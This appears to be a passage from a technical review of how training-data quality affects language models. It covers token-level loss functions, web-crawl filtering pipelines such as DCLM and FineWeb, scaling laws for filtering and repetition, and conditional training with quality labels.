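Loss truncation helped little with untranslated sentences, which models quickly learn to predict. Error norm truncation recovered almost half of the lost quality when there were many untranslated sentences. A plausible reason is that a model trained to produce French gives a low probability to the first English word in a copied sentence, but not to later ones. Skipping the first word leaves the model able to continue a copy but less likely to start one. With only 10% untranslated pairs, however, all three methods did worse than the log loss.

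Token-level methods did better than loss truncation in these comparisons, but the methods also differ in how they score text, so the comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from judging single tokens rather than whole examples.

### When is a low probability evidence of a bad token?

Li, Qiu and colleagues tested the simplest token-level rule, which skips every token with a probability below 0.2, on four modern models. They fine-tuned the models on 67,000 worked solutions to maths problems and averaged their accuracy over five tests.

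| Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | Log loss, skipping tokens below 0.2 | Plain-probability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5% | 11.1% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0% | 17.0% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2% | 22.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |

Even before fine-tuning, the models predicted this text well, giving its tokens an average probability of 0.76 to 0.81. On medical reasoning, where the average was 0.50 to 0.59, models trained with the log loss and the plain-probability loss scored within two points of each other.

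The third task was to read words drawn in large letters made of ordinary characters, which the models could hardly do. Their average token probability was between 0.01 and 0.07. With the log loss, Qwen2.5-7B learned to solve 35.2% of these puzzles exactly, and three other models solved about 1%. With the plain-probability loss, none of the models solved any, and their answers resembled the right ones less than before training. The log loss also did better in seven languages that are rare in training data, including Yoruba and Nepali. On a knowledge test in these languages, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 16.1% with the log loss and 11.5% with the plain-probability loss.

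A token's low probability is useful evidence that the token is bad only if the model already knows the subject. Otherwise, the improbable tokens include most of what the model needs to learn. Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest measuring the average probability the model assigns to the training text before choosing a loss. They warn that this measurement can mislead when a model is confidently wrong, because a loss that ignores improbable tokens would then discard the corrections.

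Larger models seem to benefit more from the plain-probability loss. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions with either this loss or the log loss. An AI judge preferred the answers of the plain-probability model 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. They attribute this trend to model size alone, but they also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) 50 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. In maths, where the learning rates differed less, the advantage also grew with size.

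### Simple and complex reasoning

Knowing the subject is not always enough to choose between the two losses. Yu, Liang and colleagues, who ran the study of incorrect reasoning traces discussed earlier, compared the losses on three sets of maths traces. The simple traces averaged 426 tokens and came from the collection of worked solutions that Li, Qiu and colleagues used. Qwen3-4B wrote the medium traces, which averaged 1,337 tokens, and the complex ones, which averaged 9,062. It wrote the complex traces in its "thinking" mode, in which it tries out ideas and corrects itself at length. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests.

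| Model | Simple, log loss | Simple, plain | Medium, log loss | Medium, plain | Complex, log loss | Complex, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8% | 37.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3% | 43.0% | 47.5% | 48.4% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 33.9% | 39.2% | 39.6% | 46.4% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 21.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 30.3% | 23.3% |

The plain-probability loss raised scores by 8.5 to 14.6 points on simple traces and by about one point or less on medium ones, but lowered them by 5 to 29 points on complex ones. Yu, Liang and colleagues think that improbable tokens are mostly noise in simple solutions, but that many of them mark important turns in the reasoning in complex traces. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are common in the complex set, and a model that doesn't learn when to use them can't reproduce the reasoning method.

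Answer lengths partly support this. After training on complex traces, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 29,192 tokens per answer with the plain-probability loss, compared with 13,817 with the log loss, so it may not have learned when to stop. But Qwen3-4B wrote only half as much with the plain-probability loss as with the log loss, perhaps because it didn't learn the longer style at all.

The reversal could have causes other than complexity, because the three sets also differ in who wrote them, and the models went through the simple set once but the others three times. The experimenters also didn't tune the training settings separately for each loss. Still, every model did better with the log loss on medium traces than with the plain-probability loss on simple ones, so better demonstrations may help more than a better loss.

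### Ignoring errors or preserving knowledge?

The gains on simple maths solutions could come from ignoring errors. Training on improbable tokens might also damage skills the model already has, even if those tokens are correct. For example, a textbook solution in an unfamiliar style could pull the model away from a method it used well.

Some results suggest that skipping improbable tokens helps by preserving abilities the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 6.0% of the problems from AIME, a hard math competition, before fine-tuning, 2.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 8.8% after training that skipped improbable tokens. In another test, Li, Qiu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on the 10% of tokens to which the original model assigned the highest probability, and this worked better than ordinary training on all the tokens. Few of the discarded 90% can have been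 errors, and the model already predicted the remaining 10% almost perfectly.

If the plain-probability loss helps by ignoring errors, it should help more when the traces contain more errors. But on medium-length traces, it raised accuracy by almost the same amount whether they ended in a correct answer (an average of 1.6 points across four models) or a wrong one (1.8 points). The loss may still be able to ignore errors in other data, since a competent model wrote these traces and its mistakes may not have been improbable.

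Yu, Liang and colleagues also trained two larger Qwen3 models only on problems that the models could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The models improved about as much as when they trained on randomly chosen problems. Much of the benefit of such fine-tuning seems to come from models making better use of what they already know, which is easier if training doesn't disturb that knowledge.

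Results on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of science knowledge, are better evidence of ignoring errors. When trained on clean labels, Qwen2.5-14B scored 95.0% with the log loss and 93.4% with the plain-probability loss. After Li, Qiu and colleagues made some of the training labels wrong, it scored 27.0% with the log loss and 91.6% with the plain-probability loss. The model had scored 82% before fine-tuning, so the plain-probability loss helped it learn from the good labels as well as resist the bad ones.

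The drop to 27.0%, barely better than guessing, is hard to explain. Li, Qiu and colleagues say only that the added noise was small. Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned a much weaker model in the ordinary way on mostly wrong labels, and it still reached 61.4% on this test. Something other than a few random errors probably contributed to the drop.

In the clean half of this experiment, the log loss did slightly better even though the model knew the subject well, which also complicates the lesson about familiar subjects. This result fits the theorem that Li, Qiu and colleagues offer in support of their account. In the theorem's full version, the plain-probability loss reduces a strong model's errors faster than the log loss at the start of training only if enough of the training tokens are wrong.

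A third explanation is that the plain-probability loss acts like a low temperature. Both studies sampled their maths answers at a temperature of 1, which puts a model with less concentrated probabilities at a disadvantage. Talwar and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 by 24 points just by lowering the temperature. On the same problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 17 points higher with the plain-probability loss than with the log loss. The medical and puzzle tests, where the plain-probability loss had no advantage, used greedy decoding. The sampling method may therefore explain part of the difference between subjects.

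The results for repeated attempts also fit this explanation. After Qwen3-4B was trained with the plain-probability loss on correct medium-length traces, its individual attempts succeeded more often, but it solved 62.5% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, about the same as before training. The log loss raised that figure to about 70%. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar gap between the two losses, but Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B did not. Repeating the maths tests at a low temperature would show how much of the advantage comes from something other than sharpening.

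### Asking a second model

A second model can help to separate bad tokens from tokens that are merely new. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, trained a reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of carefully chosen maths text, some of it written by GPT models. They then used it to select tokens from a much larger collection of maths web pages. Each token's score is its excess loss:

excess loss = loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model

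If a token has a loss of 4.6 under the model and 0.5 under the reference, its excess loss is 4.1, which suggests that the model can learn it. If the reference loss is 4.5 instead, the excess is only 0.1, and the token is probably noise or impossible to predict. Tokens that both models predict easily also have an excess loss close to zero. Training uses only the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss. Unlike the plain-probability loss, this method can concentrate on tokens that are improbable under the model, provided that the reference assigns them high probability.

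Lin and colleagues tracked the loss of individual tokens during ordinary training. The loss fell clearly for only 26% of tokens, stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%. Many of the tokens whose losses kept fluctuating were noisy.

Selecting tokens raised average accuracy on nine maths and science tests from 21.6% to 38.1% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and from 55.8% to 66.2% for Mistral-7B. Some of the gain may come from the chosen maths text rather than from avoiding bad tokens, because the ordinary models had no access to that text, either directly or through a reference model. When Lin and colleagues used the method without such text, the average gain was at most 3.3%.

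Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, worry more about easy tokens, which they think take up most of the training and outweigh the rare tokens that decide whether an argument is correct. A single easy token can't do this under the log loss, because a token with a probability of 0.99 pulls with a strength of only 0.01. But ninety of them together can pull as hard as one token with a probability of 0.1, and most tokens are easy. Reducing the weight of improbable tokens would make this problem worse, whereas selecting tokens by excess loss removes both the easy tokens and the hopeless ones.

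*Token Cleaning* (2025) adapts the approach to fine-tuning and keeps 60% of the tokens by default. It needs no separate trusted text, because it makes its first reference model by fine-tuning on a fifth of the same data. But if a mistake is common throughout the data, the reference model will learn it too, and the selection may then favor it.

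## When does removing low-quality text before training help?

Choosing tokens during training requires running a model over text that then has no effect on training. Developers of large models usually remove most poor text beforehand instead. Removing a page prevents the model from imitating it, but also from learning anything else from it, so filtering helps only if the text that replaces the page is more useful to train on.

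### From a web crawl to a training set

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a contest called DCLM around 200 billion Common Crawl documents, or 240 trillion tokens. Participants filter the same pool and train the same kind of model with fixed settings, so differences in the results come from the data. The main score is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

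DataComp-LM's own entry, DCLM-Baseline, starts by extracting the text from each web page's code and leaving out menus and other clutter. This step alone matters a good deal. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 24.1 when trained on text from a careful extractor and 20.7 when trained on the plain-text version that Common Crawl supplies.

Simple rules then remove whole pages. A language classifier drops pages that don't appear to be in English. A repetition rule drops pages with too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or short word sequences. A stop-word rule drops pages with fewer than two occurrences of very common words such as "the", "of" and "with", which removes lists of keywords and product names. After deduplication, a quality classifier makes the final selection.

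Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied these steps to a random sample of the crawl and measured how much text each one left:

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Language rule alone | 28.2% |
| These and similar rules together (RefinedWeb) | 13% |
| Rules, deduplication and quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

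In this field, "low-quality" often just means text that a filter removes. The language rule is the strictest of the three, and much of what it removes is presumably good writing in other languages.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built a similar pipeline for 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and tested most steps by training small models with and without them. An older rule, which deletes every line that doesn't end in punctuation, helped on one benchmark but removed about 30% of all tokens. They replaced it with a rule that drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. The new rule removed about 10% of tokens and, together with two other new rules, gave better results.

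Deduplication used MinHash, which summarises the five-word sequences in a document as 112 numbers, in 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers in at least one group match. If the documents share a fraction s of their five-word sequences, the chance that they count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. That is 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75, and over 99.9% when it is 0.9.

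Penedo and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once barely improved their models. It deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots, and in one snapshot from 2013, the remaining 10% was worse training data than the deleted text. The remaining text had more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Good pages probably stay online longer and get copied more, so a page that appears only once is more likely to be junk. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately gave better results.

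### What the classifiers count as good

A quality classifier learns from examples of good and ordinary text, and its scores depend heavily on which examples count as good. OpenAI used an early version to filter training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model. According to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), which rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, the good examples were books, Wikipedia and the OpenWebText collection, and the ordinary ones were random pages from Common Crawl.

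DCLM's classifier is fastText, a small program that judges a text by its words and word pairs. Its good examples are synthetic questions and answers from a dataset called OpenHermes 2.5, together with high-scoring posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The other half of its roughly 400,000 examples are random pages that had passed the earlier rules. A page therefore scores well if its wording resembles an explanation written for someone who asked. Li, Fang and colleagues compared several choices by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on the pages that scored highest:

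| Good examples | Share of pages kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 |
| Mixture similar to GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 |

A model of the same size trained on the original RefinedWeb dataset, which was built without a quality classifier, scored 36.9. So a classifier that favours text like Wikipedia may be worse than using none. Human judgments of quality were also poor predictors of which pages would help.

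More elaborate methods did not beat fastText. At 1.4 billion parameters, fastText scored 30.2. Keeping the pages that were most probable under a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers scored 29.0, asking a language model whether each page was useful scored 28.6, and no selection scored 27.5. Low log loss is thus a fairly good sign of quality if the model measuring it was trained on trusted text. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models, also uses fastText because running a language model over so many pages takes far more compute.

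The FineWeb team made a second dataset, FineWeb-Edu, by filtering for educational value. They had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school pupils so that it wouldn't favour research abstracts. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and used it to score the rest of the data. Keeping only pages rated 3 or higher cut the data from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

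With 1.71-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens from each dataset, this selection raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The selected data had more history and education but less business, entertainment and travel, and the model trained on it was worse at predicting Reddit posts and general web pages. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 partly because higher and lower thresholds gave a worse balance between knowledge tests and tests of everyday common sense.

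Neither classifier checks whether a page is true. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. The average FineWeb-Edu rating rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% to 7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a tidy page is easier to learn from. But the rewriting would presumably raise a false page's rating as much as a true one's.

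They also asked students to rate 100 pages using the instructions that the FineWeb team gave Llama. On average, the students' ratings were 0.77 points lower than a newer Llama model's, so the classifier's inflated ratings probably come partly from the Llama ratings it was trained on. But these were pages whose ratings had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

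### Why a filtered set can differ from the good examples

A natural assumption is that a classifier finds web pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, show that this is only partly right. If half of a classifier's training examples are good and half come from the web, a perfect classifier gives a page the score

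score = r / (1 + r), where r = p(page among good examples) / p(page on the web)

The score depends on how much more common a kind of text is among the good examples than on the web. Suppose plain exposition makes up 50% of both, while science questions make up 10% of the good examples and 1% of the web. Exposition scores 0.5 because it is equally common in both, and science questions score 0.91 because they are ten times as common among the good examples. A strict filter will keep the science questions and drop the exposition, even though exposition makes up half of the good examples.

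When Nait Saada and colleagues filtered training text more strictly, their 350-million-parameter models generally became more accurate on school science questions. But the models' loss on the good examples usually fell at first and then rose, in some cases above that of a model trained on unfiltered text. The loss kept falling only on the most distinctive tenth of the good examples, which also resembled the science test most closely. The higher benchmark scores therefore partly reflect a match between the filter and the benchmarks.

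They also report that filtered text can be better than unlimited good text, but their experiment shows something less surprising, that a stricter filter beat a looser one. The "high-quality" set was itself web text, the top 20% according to an earlier classifier, and a model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy. A model trained on a top 1% selection, filtered using that set as a guide, reached 53.8%.

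### Why filtering wins at a fixed compute budget

Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so the compute budget and model size determine how many tokens a developer can train on. DCLM's standard contest for models with 6.9 billion parameters allows 138 billion training tokens and supplies a pool of 7.85 trillion, so the model trains on less than 2% of the pool however it is filtered. Discarding 98% of the pool still leaves enough text for the full training run, and good pages that would otherwise have been left out take the place of bad ones.

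The scaling law that Subramanyam and colleagues fitted to artificially corrupted text puts numbers on this. In full, it is

loss = A / N^α + B / (D^β · Q^γ) + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, Q the share of clean samples, and E the loss that no amount of training removes. For language modelling, β and γ were both about 0.40. If half the samples are corrupt, replacing them with clean ones cuts the middle term by 24%, since 0.5^0.40 is 0.76. Merely removing them makes almost no difference.

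More generally, the law implies that removing corrupt samples without replacing them lowers the loss only if γ is greater than β. In translation, β was about 0.25 and γ was only 0.17, so the damaged sentence pairs still taught the model something, and deleting that half of the data would make the middle term about 5% larger. But Subramanyam and colleagues trained only one size of model for each task, so they couldn't test whether larger models tolerate more bad text.

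Filtering can go too far even when there is plenty of text. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on selections from Common Crawl, each made by discarding between 41% and 93% of the pages. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose with stricter filtering and then fell. Every selection was 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of text can't explain the fall.

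Gao attributes the drop in performance under strict filtering to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people select strongly for it. The classifier had learned to recognise text like OpenWebText2. As the filter became stricter, the share of text resembling novels held steady at first, then dropped sharply, and the share resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. By contrast, DCLM's scores were still rising when its classifier kept only a tenth of the pages, so the best threshold depends on the classifier and the tests.

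### When the good text runs out

A developer with more compute eventually has to choose between repeating the good text and adding worse text. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best 10%. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered data was ahead by 7.5 percentage points. After about 450 million, unfiltered data was better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times.

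The value of a training example can be modeled as having a half-life. The exponent that governs how fast an example reduces the error is multiplied by (1/2)^(k/τ) after k repetitions, where τ is the number of repetitions that halves it. Good examples start with a higher value, but a small filtered set repeats sooner, so its value also falls sooner. The point at which the larger unfiltered set overtakes it may not carry over to language models, because the models studied learn by comparing pairs with each other, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size.

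*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that good text remains useful for training language models after a fair amount of repetition. Ten passes over the filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one pass over a version of RefinedWeb ten times as large. This held at several compute budgets, but only with increased weight decay, a setting that pulls the network's internal numbers toward zero and discourages memorisation. In the largest experiment, with 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion tokens, ten passes scored 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with twice as much. A single pass over ten times as much text of the same quality scored 55.0, so new text was still better than repeated text.

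Developers can also repeat the best documents more often than the rest. Fang and colleagues trained models on 138 billion tokens chosen from a pool of 280 billion that contained many duplicates. A model trained on a random selection that preserved the duplicates scored 34.1. A model trained on one copy of each of the best documents, with about three passes over the set, scored 40.4. Giving better documents more copies, up to five, raised the score to 41.2. Fang and colleagues warn that if compute grows much faster than the supply of text, a few passes over the larger dataset will probably beat many passes over the filtered one.

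### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme version of that case. They fixed the pool of text instead of the budget and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with any model size and length of training. A fair test on all of Common Crawl would take far too much compute, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens and made the five filtered versions listed earlier. Each version kept the same share of the sample as it would of the whole crawl.

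Across the whole study, the models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers measured average log loss on three collections of good text: cleaned web pages, FineWeb-Edu, and synthetic textbooks and articles. They also tuned the weight decay so that the models could train on small datasets many times without memorising them too much.

With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave worse results than all five filtered versions. Even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes, the smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better with the unfiltered sample than with the four looser filters. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. The best result in this comparison, a loss of 3.37 nats per token, came from a model with 1 billion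 parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

The strictest filter would have left only 14 million of the 670 million tokens (2.1%), so Mohri and colleagues used 100 million tokens for it instead, more than the RefinedWeb version had. With a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

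These results are compatible with those of the DCLM contest, where other good text replaces whatever the filter removes. In this experiment, nothing replaces the removed text, so the choice is between many repetitions of clean text and fewer repetitions of a mixture. The rest of the mixture did surprisingly little harm to large models.

### How much compute would it take?

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text began to outperform filtered text after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens, and ten over 10 billion. For a model with 80 million parameters, it no longer did so on the largest sample. Unfiltered text therefore requires both a larger model and more training to outperform filtered text when the sample is larger.

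They extrapolated to the full 240 trillion tokens twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the data. Both estimates put the crossing near 10³⁰ operations. By the usual formula, that corresponds to a model with roughly 17 trillion parameters trained for about 40 passes under the first assumption, and a model ten times larger under the second.

That is about 2,000 times the compute of current frontier pretraining runs, which Mohri and colleagues put at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. They cite a forecast that this will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. The two extrapolations agree closely, but both rely on the same measurements and extend them to a pool 24,000 times larger than any tested. Although the exact figure is uncertain, developers who train on the whole web still have good reason to filter it.

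When the pool of text is small, it takes much less compute to reach the point where keeping nearly all of it works better than filtering. Training a 1-billion-parameter model for ten passes over 10 billion tokens takes only about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A developer who has little text, perhaps in a rare language or a narrow technical field, may therefore already have enough compute to be better off keeping nearly all of it.

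### Shuffled words and random strings

Web pages that fail a filter can still contain useful facts, so Mohri and colleagues also added text that was deliberately bad. One kind was strings of invented "words", drawn from a set of 10,000 and each made of three to eight random letters. The other was additional web pages with their words shuffled. The training data contained up to eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

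Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest model. The harm shrank as models grew, and at 330 million parameters the shuffled pages helped. After about 11 billion tokens of training, every mixture with shuffled pages beat the original sample except the one with eight times as much junk, which was still improving when training stopped. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" on the same page, so a model can still learn that they are related.

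Random strings contain no such information, and large models mostly learned to tolerate them. Adding random text equal to 20% of the sample even helped slightly. Mohri and colleagues suggest that this text may have discouraged memorisation or resembled natural text in its spacing and word lengths.

Nait Saada and colleagues also trained models on shuffled documents, but with a fixed amount of training. In most cases, training on a cleaner mixture gave a lower loss even on the dirtier one. A perfectly trained model would have done best on the dirtier mixture by training on it, but these models did better with clean text because it was easier to learn from. The researchers project that this advantage will hold in fewer cases as training data increases, which fits the finding that junk does the most harm when training is short.

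### Why larger models tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of size with a simple linear model. Suppose the data contain several tasks, and that task i turns an input x into an output y by the rule

y = uᵢ (vᵢ · x) + noise

where uᵢ and vᵢ are fixed lists of numbers. The inputs of different tasks never overlap, so the input always reveals which task it belongs to. The learner is a single matrix that handles all the tasks at once, and its rank r is the number of independent patterns it can store. The lowest possible average squared error is then

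error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + unavoidable noise

The values σ², ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much each pattern contributes to the outputs. A pattern contributes more if its task is common. The learner does best by storing the r patterns with the largest values, and it loses the rest.

If two equally strong tasks have unrelated outputs and one of them is junk that makes up 80% of the data, the junk pattern has size 0.8 and the good one has size 0.2. A rank-1 learner stores only the junk pattern, so it fails completely on the good task unless the junk is filtered out. A rank-2 learner stores both patterns, so the junk does no harm and filtering it out doesn't help.

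This argument treats the model as a matrix, so it is only an analogy for a transformer. It also assumes unlimited data and inputs that reveal their task. It fits random strings well, because a few words are enough to recognise them, but not a false sentence that begins exactly like a true one.

### What the loss on good text leaves out

The experiments measure how well a model predicts good text that follows other good text, not what the model writes. In one test, two thirds of the training text was shuffled, and the model predicted ordinary web pages better than a model trained without the shuffled text. But the advantage disappeared on the first token of a page, where nothing yet shows whether the page is shuffled. A model that matched this training set would write shuffled text about two thirds of the time when starting from an empty page.

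The full DCLM pipeline removes 98% of its web crawl, so a model that matches the unfiltered crawl will mostly produce the kind of pages the pipeline removes, unless its prompt calls for something better. Filtering changes the output directly, but in one experiment Korbak and colleagues got better results by labelling bad text than by removing it. Mohri and colleagues cite work suggesting that toxic text in pretraining makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later.

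They expect false statements that look like good text to do real damage. Their example is a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to believe it. They model this by assuming that a large, well-trained model answers a question in proportion to the answers in similar training examples. Let P be the share of those examples that are right, t the share of right ones that a filter keeps, and f the share of wrong ones that it keeps. The log loss on the right answer then falls by

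improvement = − log [ P + (1 − P) · f / t ]

Filtering helps when the filter keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose 90% of the examples are right. A filter that keeps 50% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones raises the share of right answers to about 95%. A stricter filter that keeps 2% of the right ones and 3% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones are better written, lowers it to about 86%. A classifier that judges only style could raise or lower the share of right answers.

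To see how common such falsehoods are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages about questions from MMLU and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in all four subjects, but in astronomy, biology and genetics, contradicting pages still made up 6% to 8% of the two groups combined. A model that matched those proportions would make the same mistakes at about that rate. The search also favoured subjects with rare keywords, whereas popular misconceptions tend to concern widely discussed topics.

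The paper lists other limits too. It tested only standard transformers without later training, and its samples contained fewer duplicates than the full crawl. The crawl also dates from before 2023, so it contains little text written by AI.

### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the quality of an answer depends mainly on whether the model should imitate it, so falsehoods that look like good text matter more than they do in pretraining. Discarding examples also does less harm, because the model learned most of what it needs during pretraining.

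The best-known case for a small, clean fine-tuning set is *LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. In tests with a smaller model, selecting forum answers for quality raised helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale, while increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 32,000 made no clear difference. They concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to answer.

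Recent studies support selecting data but differ on what to select. Nait Saada and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either a collection of knowledge-rich web pages or the tenth of it that their classifier scored highest, using the same number of tokens for each. Only the top tenth improved accuracy on school science questions. They reported the best score reached at any point during training, which inflates the results for both sets. The top tenth was also the part most like the test, so selecting it may have improved the data's relevance more than its quality.

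How much it helps to remove examples with wrong answers depends on the task. Removing them matters a great deal when the label is the whole answer. With reasoning traces like those Yu, Liang and colleagues studied, a filter that checks only the final answer mostly discards sound steps, though traces from a weaker model might still need the check.

Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that, outside coding, cleaning up a very bad dataset helps much more than perfecting a fairly good one. But they tested the models only on subjects covered in training, and training on wrong answers can also damage a model's behaviour in other areas, as Wang and colleagues showed with bad advice. A developer who stops filtering when scores on the trained task level off could miss that harm.

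## How do quality labels steer a model toward good text?

In conditional training, developers can keep all the text, rather than filter out bad text before training, and label each piece by quality. The model learns what good and bad text each look like, and whoever samples from it asks for good text. The method works mainly through this request, since the same model will write bad text if asked.

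### The procedure and why it works

Developers split each document into segments, such as sentences or lines of code, and have a reward model score every segment. They put a token meaning "good" in front of each segment whose score reaches a threshold and one meaning "bad" in front of the rest. They then train the model on all the text, including the labels, with ordinary maximum likelihood. To generate text, they give the model the "good" token and let it continue.

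Nothing in this loss favours good text. The method relies on the fact that the log loss is lowest when the model matches the data in every context. The label is now part of the context, so after "good", the best model gives each text the share it has among the texts that passed. Bayes' rule gives that share:

p(text | good) = p(good | text) · p(text) / p(good)

Here p(text) is the text's share of the data, p(good | text) is the chance that the scorer passes it, and p(good) is the share of all texts that pass. Since p(good) is the same for every text, asking for "good" just reweights the original data by the scorer's pass rates.

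In the running example of ten answers to one prompt, suppose that the scorer passes good answers 95% of the time, careless ones 40% and false ones 5%:

| Answer | Share of the data | Chance of passing | Share after "good" | Share after "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 95% | 88.7% | 14% |
| Careless | 20% | 40% | 10.7% | 48% |
| False | 10% | 5% | 0.7% | 38% |

The scorer labels 0.665 + 0.08 + 0.005 = 75% of all answers "good", so the false answer makes up 0.005 / 0.75, or 0.7%, of the answers with that label. If the model generates the label itself, it generates "bad" a quarter of the time, and the overall share of false answers returns to 10%.

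Quality labels can steer a model toward the correct answer even when most demonstrators make the same mistake. If 60% make the mistake and 40% answer correctly, low temperatures and loss truncation both favour the mistake because it is more common. But if a scorer labels 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the mistaken ones "good", a model trained with those labels will answer correctly 93% of the time when prompted with the label "good". If the scorer labels the mistake "good" as often as the correct answer, prompting with the label doesn't change how often the model is right.

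The same formula applies to filtering. If developers train only on the 75% of answers that pass, the best model again gives the false answer 0.7% of the time. In theory, labels produce no better output than a filter that uses the same scorer. Any advantage has to come from what a real model learns from the quarter of the text that the filter would remove, such as grammar, facts, or what bad answers look like.

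### Where the idea came from

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. They started each stretch of text with a "control code" for its source, such as Wikipedia, a Reddit forum or Amazon reviews, so nobody had to label the text by hand. When the text opened with "A knife", the code for horror stories led to a scene with a scream and a spider, and the code for reviews led to a satisfied customer who gave the knife four stars. Users could also request a star rating, which is close to a quality label but rates the product rather than the writing.

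In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to quality of performance in video games and simulated robot tasks. They wrote each recording as a repeating sequence of the total reward still to come, the current situation, and the action taken, and trained the model to predict the actions. To make it perform well, they asked for a high total reward and subtracted each reward from that total as the model earned it.

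In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room and use it on a door two rooms later. The training data were 1,000 games played at random, few of which succeeded. A model that imitated all the games succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 71.8% for a model asked for success.

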